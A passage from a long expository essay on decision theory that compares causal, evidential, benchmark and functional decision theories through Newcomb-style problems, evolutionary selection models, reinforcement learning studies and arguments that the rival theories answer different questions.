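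Schwarz replies that the principle makes sense only for what an agent can control, and an agent can't place her later bet while she is choosing boxes. She should treat her future acts like somebody else's, as a prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma treats the other prisoner's choice. If she made both choices at once, she would control the whole sequence, and the table would apply.

This is convincing for an agent who takes one box and expects $125. Had she taken both, she would still have bet "correct" and received only $25. It is less convincing for an agent who takes both boxes and gets a guaranteed $25 when another sequence of choices would have guaranteed $75. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that selects the best of the stable choices, which here means taking one box. He still accepts that it can be rational to plan one thing and then rational to do another, even when the agent's desires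 stay the same and she learns nothing relevant in between.

EDT also recommends taking one box and betting "correct", but its followers never claimed to respect causal dominance. How EDT applies to sequences of decisions is less settled. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) find only one natural way to extend CDT to an agent who alternates between acting and observing, but two for EDT, since an evidential agent can condition on either her next act or her whole policy.

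### Wedgwood's benchmark

Wedgwood tries to keep causal dominance while also getting Egan's cases right. His benchmark theory takes its probabilities from EDT but compares acts only within each state:

Σ P(K | A) · [V(A & K) − b(K)]

K ranges over the states beyond the agent's control, and the benchmark b(K) is the average value of the available acts in state K. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the average in both states and one-boxing is $500 below it, so the agent takes both boxes. In the Psychopath Button case, if only psychopaths press, then with the values used before, pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores −5, so Paul shouldn't press.

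With two options, the score is half the "wealth created" that Chloe measured in Gallow's dialogue, and it has the same drawback. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $100 in Left and $120 in Right if she predicts Left, but $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right if she predicts Right. Left scores −10 and Right −250, so the theory recommends Left, although people who take Left get $100 and those who take Right get $500. Wedgwood accepts this verdict, but reports that many philosophers he asked did not.

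With more than two options, the theory can violate dominance. Suppose act A always pays $12 and act B always pays $9. A third act, C, pays $9 if a perfect predictor forecast A, loses $21 if she forecast B, and pays nothing if she forecast C. The average payoff is $10 when she forecast A and $0 when she forecast B. Measured against these averages, A scores 2 and B scores 9, so the theory ranks B above A even though A pays $3 more in every state. Wedgwood shows that adding terrible options can reverse his theory's verdict, and calls this a significant defect. He considers other benchmarks, such as the best option in each state. With that benchmark, the score measures the agent's expected regret, and A beats B again.

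### A vote among future selves

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), Briggs argues that it is no accident that EDT, CDT and benchmark theory all have counterexamples. Each possible act would give the agent different evidence, and so a different view of her options. Briggs treats the possible future selves who would hold these views as voters, and a decision theory as a voting rule. In Death in Damascus, the self who stays votes for Aleppo and the self who leaves votes for Damascus. Briggs concludes that no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can.

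Two conditions are enough to produce a conflict of this kind:

- *Unanimity*: if every possible future self ranks A above B, the theory ranks A above B.
- *Only those concerned vote*: how the theory ranks A against B depends only on what the self who does A and the self who does B think of those two acts.

Now let a perfect predictor fill three boxes, of which the agent may take one.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
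|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| Take B | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| Take C | $20 | $0 | $10 |

The self who takes A is sure that the forecast was A, so she judges every box by the first column. Likewise, the B-self uses the second column and the C-self uses the third. The A-self and the B-self rank A above B, but the C-self disagrees. If we changed the payoffs in the third column so that she agreed, unanimity would put A above B. But her preferences don't count when comparing A with B, so the change can't affect their ranking, and A must already rank above B. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C and C above A. These rankings form a cycle, so no theory that ranks acts consistently can meet both conditions. Changing the dollar amounts doesn't remove the cycle as long as each self keeps the same order.

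EDT violates unanimity. It compares the A-self's opinion of A with the B-self's opinion of B, and here it values every box at $10. The violation is clearer in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxing self and the two-boxing self would each rather have both boxes, but EDT recommends taking one. CDT respects unanimity but counts every self's opinion, weighted by the agent's present probability of becoming that self. If she is nearly sure that she will take C, CDT ranks B above A, even though the A-self and the B-self both disagree. Benchmark theory ranks the boxes in a cycle if we apply it to two at a time. If we average over all three, it ranks them equally, but averaging can override a unanimous preference, as the case with the $12 act showed.

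Briggs doesn't think the conflict arises often. Briggs uses the tickle defence to argue that most decisions resemble elections in which all the voters agree, and that in these cases every plausible theory gives the same advice.

### Which condition to give up

An evidential theorist can reject unanimity by asking why the preferences of those selves should count. Each self in Newcomb's problem treats the contents of the box as settled and asks how much more she could have gained. This is how causal theorists compare acts, so the selves' unanimous preference for two boxes just restates causal dominance. A causal theorist can give a similar reply to demands for consistency over time. A plan includes choices the agent doesn't yet control, and the causal theorist sees no reason for her to choose now as if she controlled them.

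Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) choose what they would have planned in advance, so they often don't need to pay to avoid their own later choices. But they violate MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, because they must sometimes take an option they know is worse.

Two-boxers don't have to defend causal dominance. Spencer and Wells reject it, and argue for two-boxing from a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. Their Frustrater case closely resembles the seller's two boxes, so a two-boxer who takes the Frustrater's envelope has a natural reason to keep her dollar in the seller's case too.

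## Does natural or artificial selection favour a decision procedure?

One could compare decision theories by putting followers of each in the same environment and seeing whose numbers grow, rather than by arguing about conditions. This is the method of evolutionary game theory, where a type's success often depends on which other types are present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces the idea to R. A. Fisher's explanation of why males and females are about equally common. If one sex is scarce, its members have more offspring each, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren until the numbers even out.

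### Types that grow with their payoffs

The standard model is replicator dynamics, in which types grow in proportion to their payoffs. If a type makes up a share *x* of the population and earns *F* when the population average is *F̄*, its share in the next generation is

*x* × *F* / *F̄*.

Types that earn more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. The model does not require genes. Skyrms (2007) points out that the same kind of dynamics can describe cultural evolution or social learning, as when people copy their more successful neighbours.

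To calculate a type's payoff, we need to know whom its members meet. If pairs form at random, everyone is equally likely to meet a cooperator. But relatives often live close together, and people choose their company. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argued that the right formula for such cases comes from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. For a type B,

F(B) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ | B) · U(B & Aᵢ)

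where P(Aᵢ | B) is the proportion of B's partners who belong to type Aᵢ, and U(B & Aᵢ) is what B earns against them. This has the same form as EDT's formula, with reproductive success in place of utility.

Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives one's partner 3. Each player has a probability *r* of meeting her own type for certain, and otherwise meets someone at random. If cooperators make up a share *x* of the population, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. Their payoffs are

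F(cooperate) = 3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − 1

F(defect) = 3(1 − *r*)*x*

Cooperators' average payoff exceeds defectors' by 3*r* − 1, so cooperators spread whenever *r* is above one third, however rare they are. For example, a population might start with 10% cooperators, with everyone receiving a basic payoff of 2 so that no total is negative. If *r* is one half, cooperators earn 2.65 and defectors 2.15, and the cooperators' share rises to 12% in one generation. If pairing is random, cooperators earn 1.3 and defectors 2.3, and the cooperators' share falls to about 6%.

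In any single meeting, a cooperator would still have earned 1 more by defecting. Cooperators spread because they tend to meet one another, and Skyrms (2002) notes that the reason they do doesn't matter. The twin prisoner's dilemma is the extreme case, in which *r* is 1.

An observer can use the formula to measure how well each type does, but it applies equally to bacteria, which don't calculate anything, so it doesn't show that evolution favours EDT. An EDT agent might even defect in a population where cooperators are spreading. If she knows her own type, she already knows how likely her partner is to cooperate, and her choice may give her no further evidence.

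### Newcomb's problem under selection

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, present a model in which evolution favours agents who take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utilities. The model randomly matches members of two populations, predictors and "predictees". A predictor observes the predictee's type and can foresee her choice from it. Predictees who follow what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle take their predictability into account and choose one box. Those who follow the Disconnection Principle ignore it and choose both.

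With the usual payoffs and a predictor who is 99% accurate about both types, one-boxers earn ninety times as much as two-boxers on average, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows ninetyfold each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, one-boxers would reach about 48% after one generation and 99% after two.

Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A player's type exists before the forecast and influences both the forecast and her choice. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the whole model, including its account of how people with a profitable disposition to one-box could become common.

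Topper (2020) tests FDT by computer simulation in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. His first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors represent followers of CDT. Each player sees a signal of her opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only if the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT agent, because only then is the opponent likely to be running the same algorithm.

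In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After every 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also assigns a random type to 0.1% of them, as a kind of mutation. FDT agents eventually take over if the signal is accurate enough. At an accuracy of 60% or less, they always defect and so spread no faster than CDT agents. They begin to win at around 65%.

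Topper also reports that FDT can invade a population dominated by CDT, but that CDT can't invade one dominated by FDT. His own results weaken the claim that FDT can invade. When he started with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent and turned mutation off, the ratio stayed about the same. With mutation on, FDT agents began cooperating with one another only when the two groups were roughly equally large. Random mutation seems to have evened out the groups, since it keeps converting members of the larger one.

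The second half holds only because no defector can fake the signal. If a defector could pass for an FDT agent as reliably as real ones do, she would earn an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against an FDT agent, while FDT agents earn 6.7 from each other. Such impostors would spread, at least until FDT agents stopped trusting the signal.

Topper's second game is the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is 99% accurate. An FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, and a CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT agents take over quickly, even if everyone follows CDT at the start and the first FDT agents arise by mutation. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate for the prizes on offer, FDT agents also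 take both boxes, so selection favours neither type.

Topper says he would rather settle the issue empirically than by philosophical argument, but his simulation only adds up payoffs that he could calculate in advance, and largely does. It also omits EDT, as a reader complained in a comment on *Found Paper* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a forum post about his work. EDT agents might well have matched FDT agents in the prisoner's dilemma if they treated their own choices as evidence about each other's choices, but they would have done as badly as CDT agents with the transparent boxes.

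Another reader gave a simpler case that separates EDT from FDT. An agent sees either $1 or $100 in a transparent box and may take it or leave it. If a predictor expects her to leave $1, it puts in $100 with 99% probability. If it expects her to take $1, it puts in $1 with 99% probability. EDT agents take whatever they see and average $1.99. FDT agents leave $1 but take $100, and average $99. The first reader objected that the comparison depends on when one starts measuring. For selection, the measurement starts before the agent sees the box, because everything that happens to a type affects its population.

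### Emotions that others can see

The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) how people might have solved the problem of impostors. He argued that emotions such as guilt and anger commit us to acts that are against our interests at the time. A person who would feel terrible about cheating keeps her promises even when nobody could catch her, and an angry person retaliates even when he would be better off letting the matter go. These emotions also show in the face and voice and are hard to fake. People can therefore pick out trustworthy partners, and the trustworthy earn more together than cheats do.

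Frank didn't expect cheats to disappear, because checking people takes effort. Suppose two honest partners gain 2 each, an honest person loses 1 to a cheat, a cheat gains 3 from an honest person, and two cheats gain nothing. An honest person who gives up 0.5 to make sure her partner is honest is left with 1.5. If she doesn't check and a share *h* of the population is honest, she averages 3*h* − 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if *h* is below five sixths. Above that level nobody checks, so cheats do better than honest people. Below it all honest people check, so cheats can pair only with each other and gain nothing. The population settles near five honest people for every cheat.

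Topper thinks humans live in something like his simulated environment. Poker players study one another's faces, and some biologists think detecting and concealing lies drove the evolution of human intelligence. He says one way to look trustworthy is to be trustworthy, which may be why norms such as honour evolved.

Frank's account, however, doesn't require anyone to stop following CDT. If a hitchhiker would feel guilty enough about not paying that he would give up $2,000 to avoid the feeling, CDT recommends paying the $1,000 fare. A driver who can see this in his face will pick him up. Selection can make a man pay by changing how he reasons, but also by changing what he wants, as Schwarz's designer did with causal agents who care about others. If the two kinds of people behave alike, we can't infer from the number of survivors which procedure they use.

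### What a learner is rewarded for

Artificial agents can learn a decision procedure within a single lifetime. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that have earned more. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, a common type that estimates the reward for each action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate.

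They use driverless cars to illustrate the problem. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, the records might show that careful driving was better, because other drivers wouldn't know which style to expect. But if the car then always drove carefully, other drivers could learn this and cut in front of it. The reward therefore depends on the car's policy as well as its action that day. A policy here specifies how likely the agent is to take each action.

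In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *q* that the program will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box holds 10 if full, and the other always holds 5. Actions and policies then earn the following on average:

- one-boxing, under the current policy: 10*q*
- two-boxing, under the current policy: 10*q* + 5
- the policy as a whole: *q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*)(10*q* + 5) = 5 + 5*q*

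The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of *q*, two-boxing earns the program 5 more than one-boxing, so it takes both boxes more and more often, until it always takes both and earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, keeps exploring and ends up with accurate estimates, the policy must be ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, meaning that no other action is better given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would earn. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best can't do that, so it never settles on a policy.

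If the predictor instead forecasts each act with fixed accuracy and the program can't randomise unpredictably, an ordinary learner will learn to one-box, like Oesterheld's agent who kept notes on what had worked. The same learning rule can therefore lead to one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whether the predictor responds to each act or to the probabilities with which the program chooses it.

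Some recent experiments instead score whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that judges each policy by the worst outcome it considers possible where it has no basis for assigning probabilities. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box earns 10α and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 55%, and the agent switches to it at that point.

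Aryal and colleagues say that their agent took one box for the correct reason. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown worst case to guard against. It took one box because they had programmed it to compare policies while letting the forecast vary with the policy. An ordinary expected-value calculation over the same policies would have given the same answer.

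| | What receives the score | Result in a Newcomb-like problem |
|---|---|---|
| Albert and Heiner | a type that predictors can observe | one-boxers spread |
| Topper | a type, over many rounds with transparent boxes | one-boxers spread if the predictor is accurate enough |
| Bell and colleagues, when the predictor knows the policy | each act, under the current policy | a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on two boxes |
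| Bell and colleagues, when the predictor forecasts the act | each act, together with its usual forecast | an ordinary learner can learn to take one box |
| Aryal and colleagues | a whole policy, with known payoffs | one box above 55% accuracy |

The person who gives the reward may also have a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants a high score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who can't see into the opaque box will score one-boxing higher if she calculates expected utility as EDT does, and two-boxing higher if she calculates it as CDT does. An agent that wants only the score, and knows how she calculates it, will do whatever her theory recommends, even if the agent itself follows the other theory.

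### From selected to rational

None of these results shows by itself that the winning procedure is rational. One reason is that selection acts on types, and a type can spread or die out because of effects unrelated to its members' choices. Suppose an inherited lesion makes people smoke and also kills half of its carriers before they have children. If half the population carries it, only a third of the next generation will, and smoking will become rarer although it harms nobody. A person without the lesion who gave up smoking because smokers were dying out would be making a mistake.

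Selection also favours reproduction, or whatever else makes a type multiply, and people may want something else. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* explains that an optimal choice maximises utility in decision theory but fitness in evolutionary biology. Someone who wants no children and has none may have chosen well. Topper avoids this difficulty by assumption, because his program copies agents according to the utility they earn.

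Even an agent who wanted as many offspring as possible might not make the choices that selection favours. For example, one type of plant might leave two descendants every year, while another leaves four in a wet year and an average of half a descendant in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, the second type averages more descendants per year, 2.25 compared with 2. But over one wet year and one dry year, the first type's line grows fourfold and the second's only twofold, so selection favours the first.

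A third gap is that selection depends on past environments. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an agent chooses between two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that usually gives the higher reward occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, their cautious agent had a median shortfall of 9.6 from the best possible result, compared with 609.6 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. A population that had evolved among risky levers would be full of cautious agents, which would do badly if the levers became safe.

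Skyrms similarly argues that different social arrangements have evolved in different circumstances, that the existing ones are "not altogether admirable", and that we can try to change them. We can also ask whether to change a decision-making habit that we inherited from ancestors who mostly dealt with relatives and neighbours.

A defender of selection as evidence can accept all this and still point out that we trust our eyesight partly because of how it evolved. Animals that misjudged the edges of cliffs left fewer descendants, so it is no accident that we see edges fairly well. Likewise, if a way of choosing keeps spreading across many different environments because it gets its followers what they want, its spread is no accident. The lesion case doesn't meet this condition, since the smokers' choices didn't contribute to their deaths. Cultural selection may meet it more often than genetic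 selection, because people can copy those who achieve the goals they share. If the followers of some theory died out wherever others could predict their choices even slightly, its defenders would have to explain why.

This is a good argument for trusting a selected procedure in environments like those that produced it. A parent or programmer who expects such an environment should take it seriously, whichever theory she accepts. It is a weaker argument about which choices are rational, because we can't check a way of choosing as we check eyesight. We can compare what an animal sees with where the cliff is. To check a selected way of choosing, we would need to know already whether leaving the $1,000 behind was a mistake, and we can't learn that by counting the surviving one-boxers.

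## Do the rival theories answer different questions?

Average winnings, imagined cases, formal conditions and selection have all failed to settle which decision theory is better, perhaps because the theories don't conflict. Two people arguing over whether New York is bigger than Los Angeles don't disagree if one means population and the other means land area. Similarly, defenders of the rival theories might be describing different games, using "ought" in different senses, or meaning different things by "agent".

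### Two games with the same boxes

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that Newcomb's problem mixes up two games. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The paper calls someone who reasons like this Fearful, and someone who takes both boxes Realist. They factor the joint probability of the choice *y* and the forecast *g* differently:

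- Fearful: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)
- Realist: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Both equations are true of any two variables, but Fearful and Realist disagree about who controls which factor. Fearful thinks the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), her accuracy about each choice, and he himself sets only P(*y*). Realist thinks the predictor sets P(*g*) and he can make his choice independent of *g*.

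Fearful and Realist can't both be right. Suppose Realist takes both boxes with probability ¾ whatever the forecast, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability *p*. The predictor is then right about two-boxing with probability *p* and about one-boxing with probability 1 − *p*. These sum to 1, so the predictor can't be 99% accurate about both choices, or even 51%. That accuracy is possible only if Realist always makes the same choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies the game, and then has one clear answer. They add that the analysis would be the same if the forecast came after the choice. Fearful would then worry that the predictor could see what he had done, while Realist would assume that he could hide it.

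The proof is sound, but Realist thinks his choice and the forecast are statistically independent, so he isn't a causal decision theorist. A causal theorist accepts the predictor's 99% record and says only that her choice doesn't cause the forecast. Defenders of CDT and EDT can therefore agree on every probability in the game and still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

### One graph, three operations

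*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts the theories into a single model. A mechanised graph contains the ordinary variables, here the decision, the forecast and the payoff, plus a variable for the mechanism that governs each one. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's decision rule, which affects both her decision and, through the predictor's method, the forecast. The decision and the forecast determine the payoff.

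Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to have a one-boxing rule or a two-boxing rule, and the forecast matches her rule 99% of the time. An EDT agent conditions on her decision. If she takes one box, she can infer which rule she has, and so what the predictor probably forecast. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision. She can then infer nothing about her rule from her choice, so she still gives the million a 50% chance of being there. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the forecast.

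| | Operation | Chance of the million: one box / both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | condition on the decision | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | intervene on the decision | 50% / 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| FDT | intervene on the rule | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

All three agents use the same variables, arrows and starting probabilities, so they are playing the same game. They disagree about which change to imagine when comparing acts, much as Greene's experimenters could disagree about which variable to change.

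Some problems are badly posed. In one version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor fills the box if and only if she forecasts that the agent will take one box. An agent who takes one box only when the million is missing would make every forecast wrong, so nobody could predict her with 99% accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the forecast depend on the agent's rule, such as what she would do if she saw a full box. Newcomb's original problem doesn't have this flaw, because the agent can't see the forecast.

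### One prisoner or two?

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the theories do need different causal graphs. If we think of causes physically, the twins' shared program is a common cause of both their rules, and changing one twin's rule doesn't change the other's. FDT treats causes "logically", so changing either rule changes both.

Some critics conclude that we can't directly compare FDT with CDT. They say that a causal theorist thinks of an agent as a particular physical thing, and a follower of FDT thinks of it as an algorithm that may run in several places. Where the causal theorist sees two agents in two rooms, the follower of FDT sees, in effect, a single agent choosing for both rooms. On this view, the two theories are solving different problems, so it is misleading to say that FDT "outperforms" CDT on the grounds that its followers get $1,000,000 each instead of $1,000. Similarly, two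 people might agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about whether fish feel any. They would give different advice about fishing without disagreeing about ethics.

The critics also argue that good results can't show that a picture of the agent is correct. They imagine a "genetic decision theory", on which an agent is a set of genes. If identical twins both followed it, they would cooperate and do well, but that is no reason to think they are one agent. An obvious reply is that the genetic picture makes false predictions, since identical twins often choose differently. A follower of this theory would cooperate even with a twin who followed CDT and defected. The critics accept this, but say that we should then argue about which picture is accurate rather than about payoffs.

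Accuracy doesn't settle the twin case either, because a causal theorist correctly predicts that she and her twin will both defect. She can also accept that they run the same program while denying that this gives her a reason to cooperate. An evidential theorist can think of the prisoners as two separate people and still cooperate. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, it makes no difference to her whether an agent is a body or an algorithm, because evidence about what she does is also evidence about what agents like her do.

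They classify theories by two features. One is whether an agent conditions, intervenes on physical causes or intervenes on logical ones. The other is whether she is "updateful", choosing an act in light of what she has observed, or "updateless", choosing a rule without using her observations. This gives six theories, including the familiar three:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
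|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless functional (FDT) | one box | one box | cooperate |

FDT and CDT differ in the transparent problem because an FDT agent sets aside what she has seen. The difference can't come from how the theories picture the agent, since an updateless causal agent thinks of herself as a single physical thing and still takes one box.

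### Without the word "rational"

Another version of the thesis, which Horgan gives in *Essays on Paradoxes*, is that our ordinary concept of practical rationality includes standards that can conflict, and that Newcomb's problem arises because they do. Lewis similarly credited one-boxers with "V-rationality", valuing an act for the news it brings, and two-boxers with "U-rationality", valuing it for its effects. Each side might then be right by its own standard.

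Philosophers also distinguish what someone ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given her beliefs. Schwarz uses a Newcomb problem to show how the two could differ under EDT. Whatever is in the opaque box, the agent would do better to take both boxes, and she knows this, yet under EDT she ought to take only the opaque one. CDT also uses the agent's own probabilities, so both theories are about what she should do given her beliefs, and this distinction doesn't show that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions.

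One way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal is to ban the disputed word and see what people still disagree about. A cook and a botanist who disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit can drop the word "fruit" and agree that a tomato contains seeds and belongs in a salad. Without the word "rational", a two-boxer can say, "If I took only one box, I would have $1,000 less than if I took both." A one-boxer can say, "If I take only one box, I'll almost certainly get the million, and if I take both, I almost certainly won't." Each accepts the other's statement, so the dispute looks verbal so far.

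Defenders of the rival theories still disagree about which statement to act on. Paul Horwich asks whether we should choose an act only for what it might bring about, or whether it is enough that the act is highly correlated with something desirable. The two sides answer this question differently, even though it doesn't use the word "rational." Horwich rejects the causal answer partly because it separates what we ought to do from what we ought to hope for. A two-boxer who would prefer to learn that she had taken one box accepts that separation.

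*Two-boxing is irrational* argues that the two-boxer's aim, which it describes as "getting more than I would if I were to one-box", isn't intelligible. This claim seems too strong. A shopper who uses a coupon aims to pay less than he would have paid without it, and that aim is easy to understand. A one-boxer can likewise understand the two-boxer's aim and think it is the wrong one to have.

### The agent still has to choose

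The cook and the botanist can leave their disagreement unresolved, but an agent in front of two boxes must either take the $1,000 or leave it. If she asks a one-boxer and a two-boxer for advice, she can follow only one of them, however carefully they define their terms. Both advisers are answering at least the question of what she should do, which is a serious problem for the claim that they are talking past each other. Horgan can accept this and reply that our concept of rationality doesn't answer that question. The agent would then have to choose between two standards that support different choices of boxes.

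*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, which denies that there is a fact about which theory is better, lists eight things that "better" might mean. We might imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. The forecast then needn't match what she does, so CDT comes out ahead. Or we might compare the outcomes of people who actually choose as each theory recommends, and then EDT comes out ahead almost by definition. We could also imagine the miracle happening when somebody specifies the agent's programming, or ask which programmers produce the most successful agents. Once we choose one of these meanings, there is nothing left to debate about which theory is better.

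The essay also compares Newcomb's problem with a case in which someone has fallen off the Empire State Building. According to "Floating Decision Theory", he should drift to the ground, which would be excellent advice if it were physically possible. The essay argues that an agent in Newcomb's problem whose choice is predictable is likewise physically unable to choose differently. One reader replied that someone who really can float should do so, and that a decision theory should deal with the options people have. The comparison also leaves out that the falling man will hit the ground whatever he decides, while the agent will take whichever boxes she decides to take.

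Another reader compared decision theory to chemistry before anyone knew of elements. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each had useful ways of thinking about materials, and it might have seemed that none was best, until modern chemistry proved far more accurate and useful than any of them. A third reader thought this comparison applied only to people who want to build useful agents, and that most arguments about decision theory seem to be about rationality itself.

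Even if anti-realism is true, it doesn't show that the parties are answering different questions. A couple can disagree about whether to live by the sea or in the mountains, even if no fact makes either choice correct. They disagree because they can't do both. If the anti-realist is right, the one-boxer and the two-boxer likewise disagree about the same question, even though it has no true answer.

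### Changing what "cause" means

Huw Price, who set out the "why ain'cha rich?" argument with Ahmed, later tried to make EDT and CDT agree. His paper *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) begins with Lewis's view that chances are, by definition, what should normally guide our degrees of belief. Lewis made an exception for people with direct evidence of the future, such as a reliable crystal ball.

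In one of Price's examples, God offers someone a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Satan truthfully adds that when she bets on this coin, it lands tails about 99% of the time. If she goes by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. If she goes by Satan's evidence, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50. Lewis's exception suggests that she should bet on tails. But if she is also free not to bet, his version of CDT seems to recommend heads, because it ignores what her betting indicates about the coin. Price thinks Lewis should have let evidence override causation, as he let it override chance.

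He therefore proposes to define causation by its role in decisions. An outcome causally depends on an act if and only if an expert agent would treat the act as changing the outcome's probability when deciding whether to perform it. On this definition, the choice in a Newcomb problem counts as a cause of what is in the box if the correlation between them would hold even when a random device made the choice. CDT then recommends taking one box.

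Price uses the random device to separate this case from the smoking lesion. If we assigned people to smoke or abstain at random, the smokers would be no more likely than the abstainers to have the lesion, so he recommends smoking. He argues that someone who is still deliberating should ignore any correlation that a random assignment would break. While she is deciding, she can't treat her own act as already fixed by facts she might know about.

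Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick. He replies that causal theorists may keep their own sense of "cause", but must then explain why causes in that sense should guide choices when the evidence favors a different choice. He cites Horgan's complaint that two-boxers rely on claims about what would have happened and defend that reliance with more such claims. But a two-boxer can ask why she should give up $1,000 for evidence of something she can't affect, in her sense of "cause". Price has taken a side on this question, but his definition doesn't answer it for her.

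Leslie (1991) shows that one can stop using the word "cause" here and still give the same advice about what to do. He imagines a universe whose other half contains an exact double of him. If he throws a stone, his double throws one too. He says he only "quasi-causes" the double's throw, but that quasi-causing is just as good for getting things done. Someone who disagrees with him about whether to throw the stone isn't disagreeing about how to use "cause".

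Price's proposal brings the theories closer together than his one-boxing suggests. He admits that a realistic predictor would fail to foresee random choices, so by his test a player facing such a predictor should take both boxes. In Neal's Toronto case, assigning a single player to one box at random wouldn't change what the majority do. The test also seems to favour defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma, if randomly assigning one prisoner's choice wouldn't change the other's. Simon Huttegger also finds partial agreement. Using models of how people deliberate, he argues that examining one's own beliefs and desires can break the correlation between acts and states more often than critics of the tickle defence thought, though not always.

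### Agreeing on the act

Even when EDT and CDT recommend the same act, they may not support the same reasoning. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT can't properly represent a common kind of situation, in which the best act has no influence on the outcome. For example, a patient might have an 80% chance of recovering if his doctor leaves him alone and a 60% chance if she gives him a drug. The natural thought is that leaving him alone has no influence on his recovery, and that it is better because the drug does harm.

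Suppose the doctor initially thinks she is equally likely to do either. She then puts his overall chance of recovery at 70%, and learning that she will leave him alone raises it to 80%. By EDT's standard, leaving him alone is therefore good news about his recovery, not neutral. Different numbers wouldn't avoid this problem, because the overall chance is a weighted average of the chances given each act. If one act leaves it unchanged, the other must too.

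An evidential theorist can reply that EDT still recommends leaving the patient alone, and that it only needs to rank acts. Vassend answers that a complete theory should also capture why one act is better than another. He adds that if evidential theorists may get their probabilities however they like, nothing distinguishes EDT from CDT. If the evidential theorist insists that she is only ranking acts, she and Vassend are asking partly different questions.

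Other parts of the dispute disappear once people say what they mean. A causal theorist can let a follower of FDT say she "controls" her twin, as long as the follower doesn't use the word as an argument for cooperating. A programmer choosing a decision procedure doesn't have to contradict a philosopher defending a criterion of rational choice.

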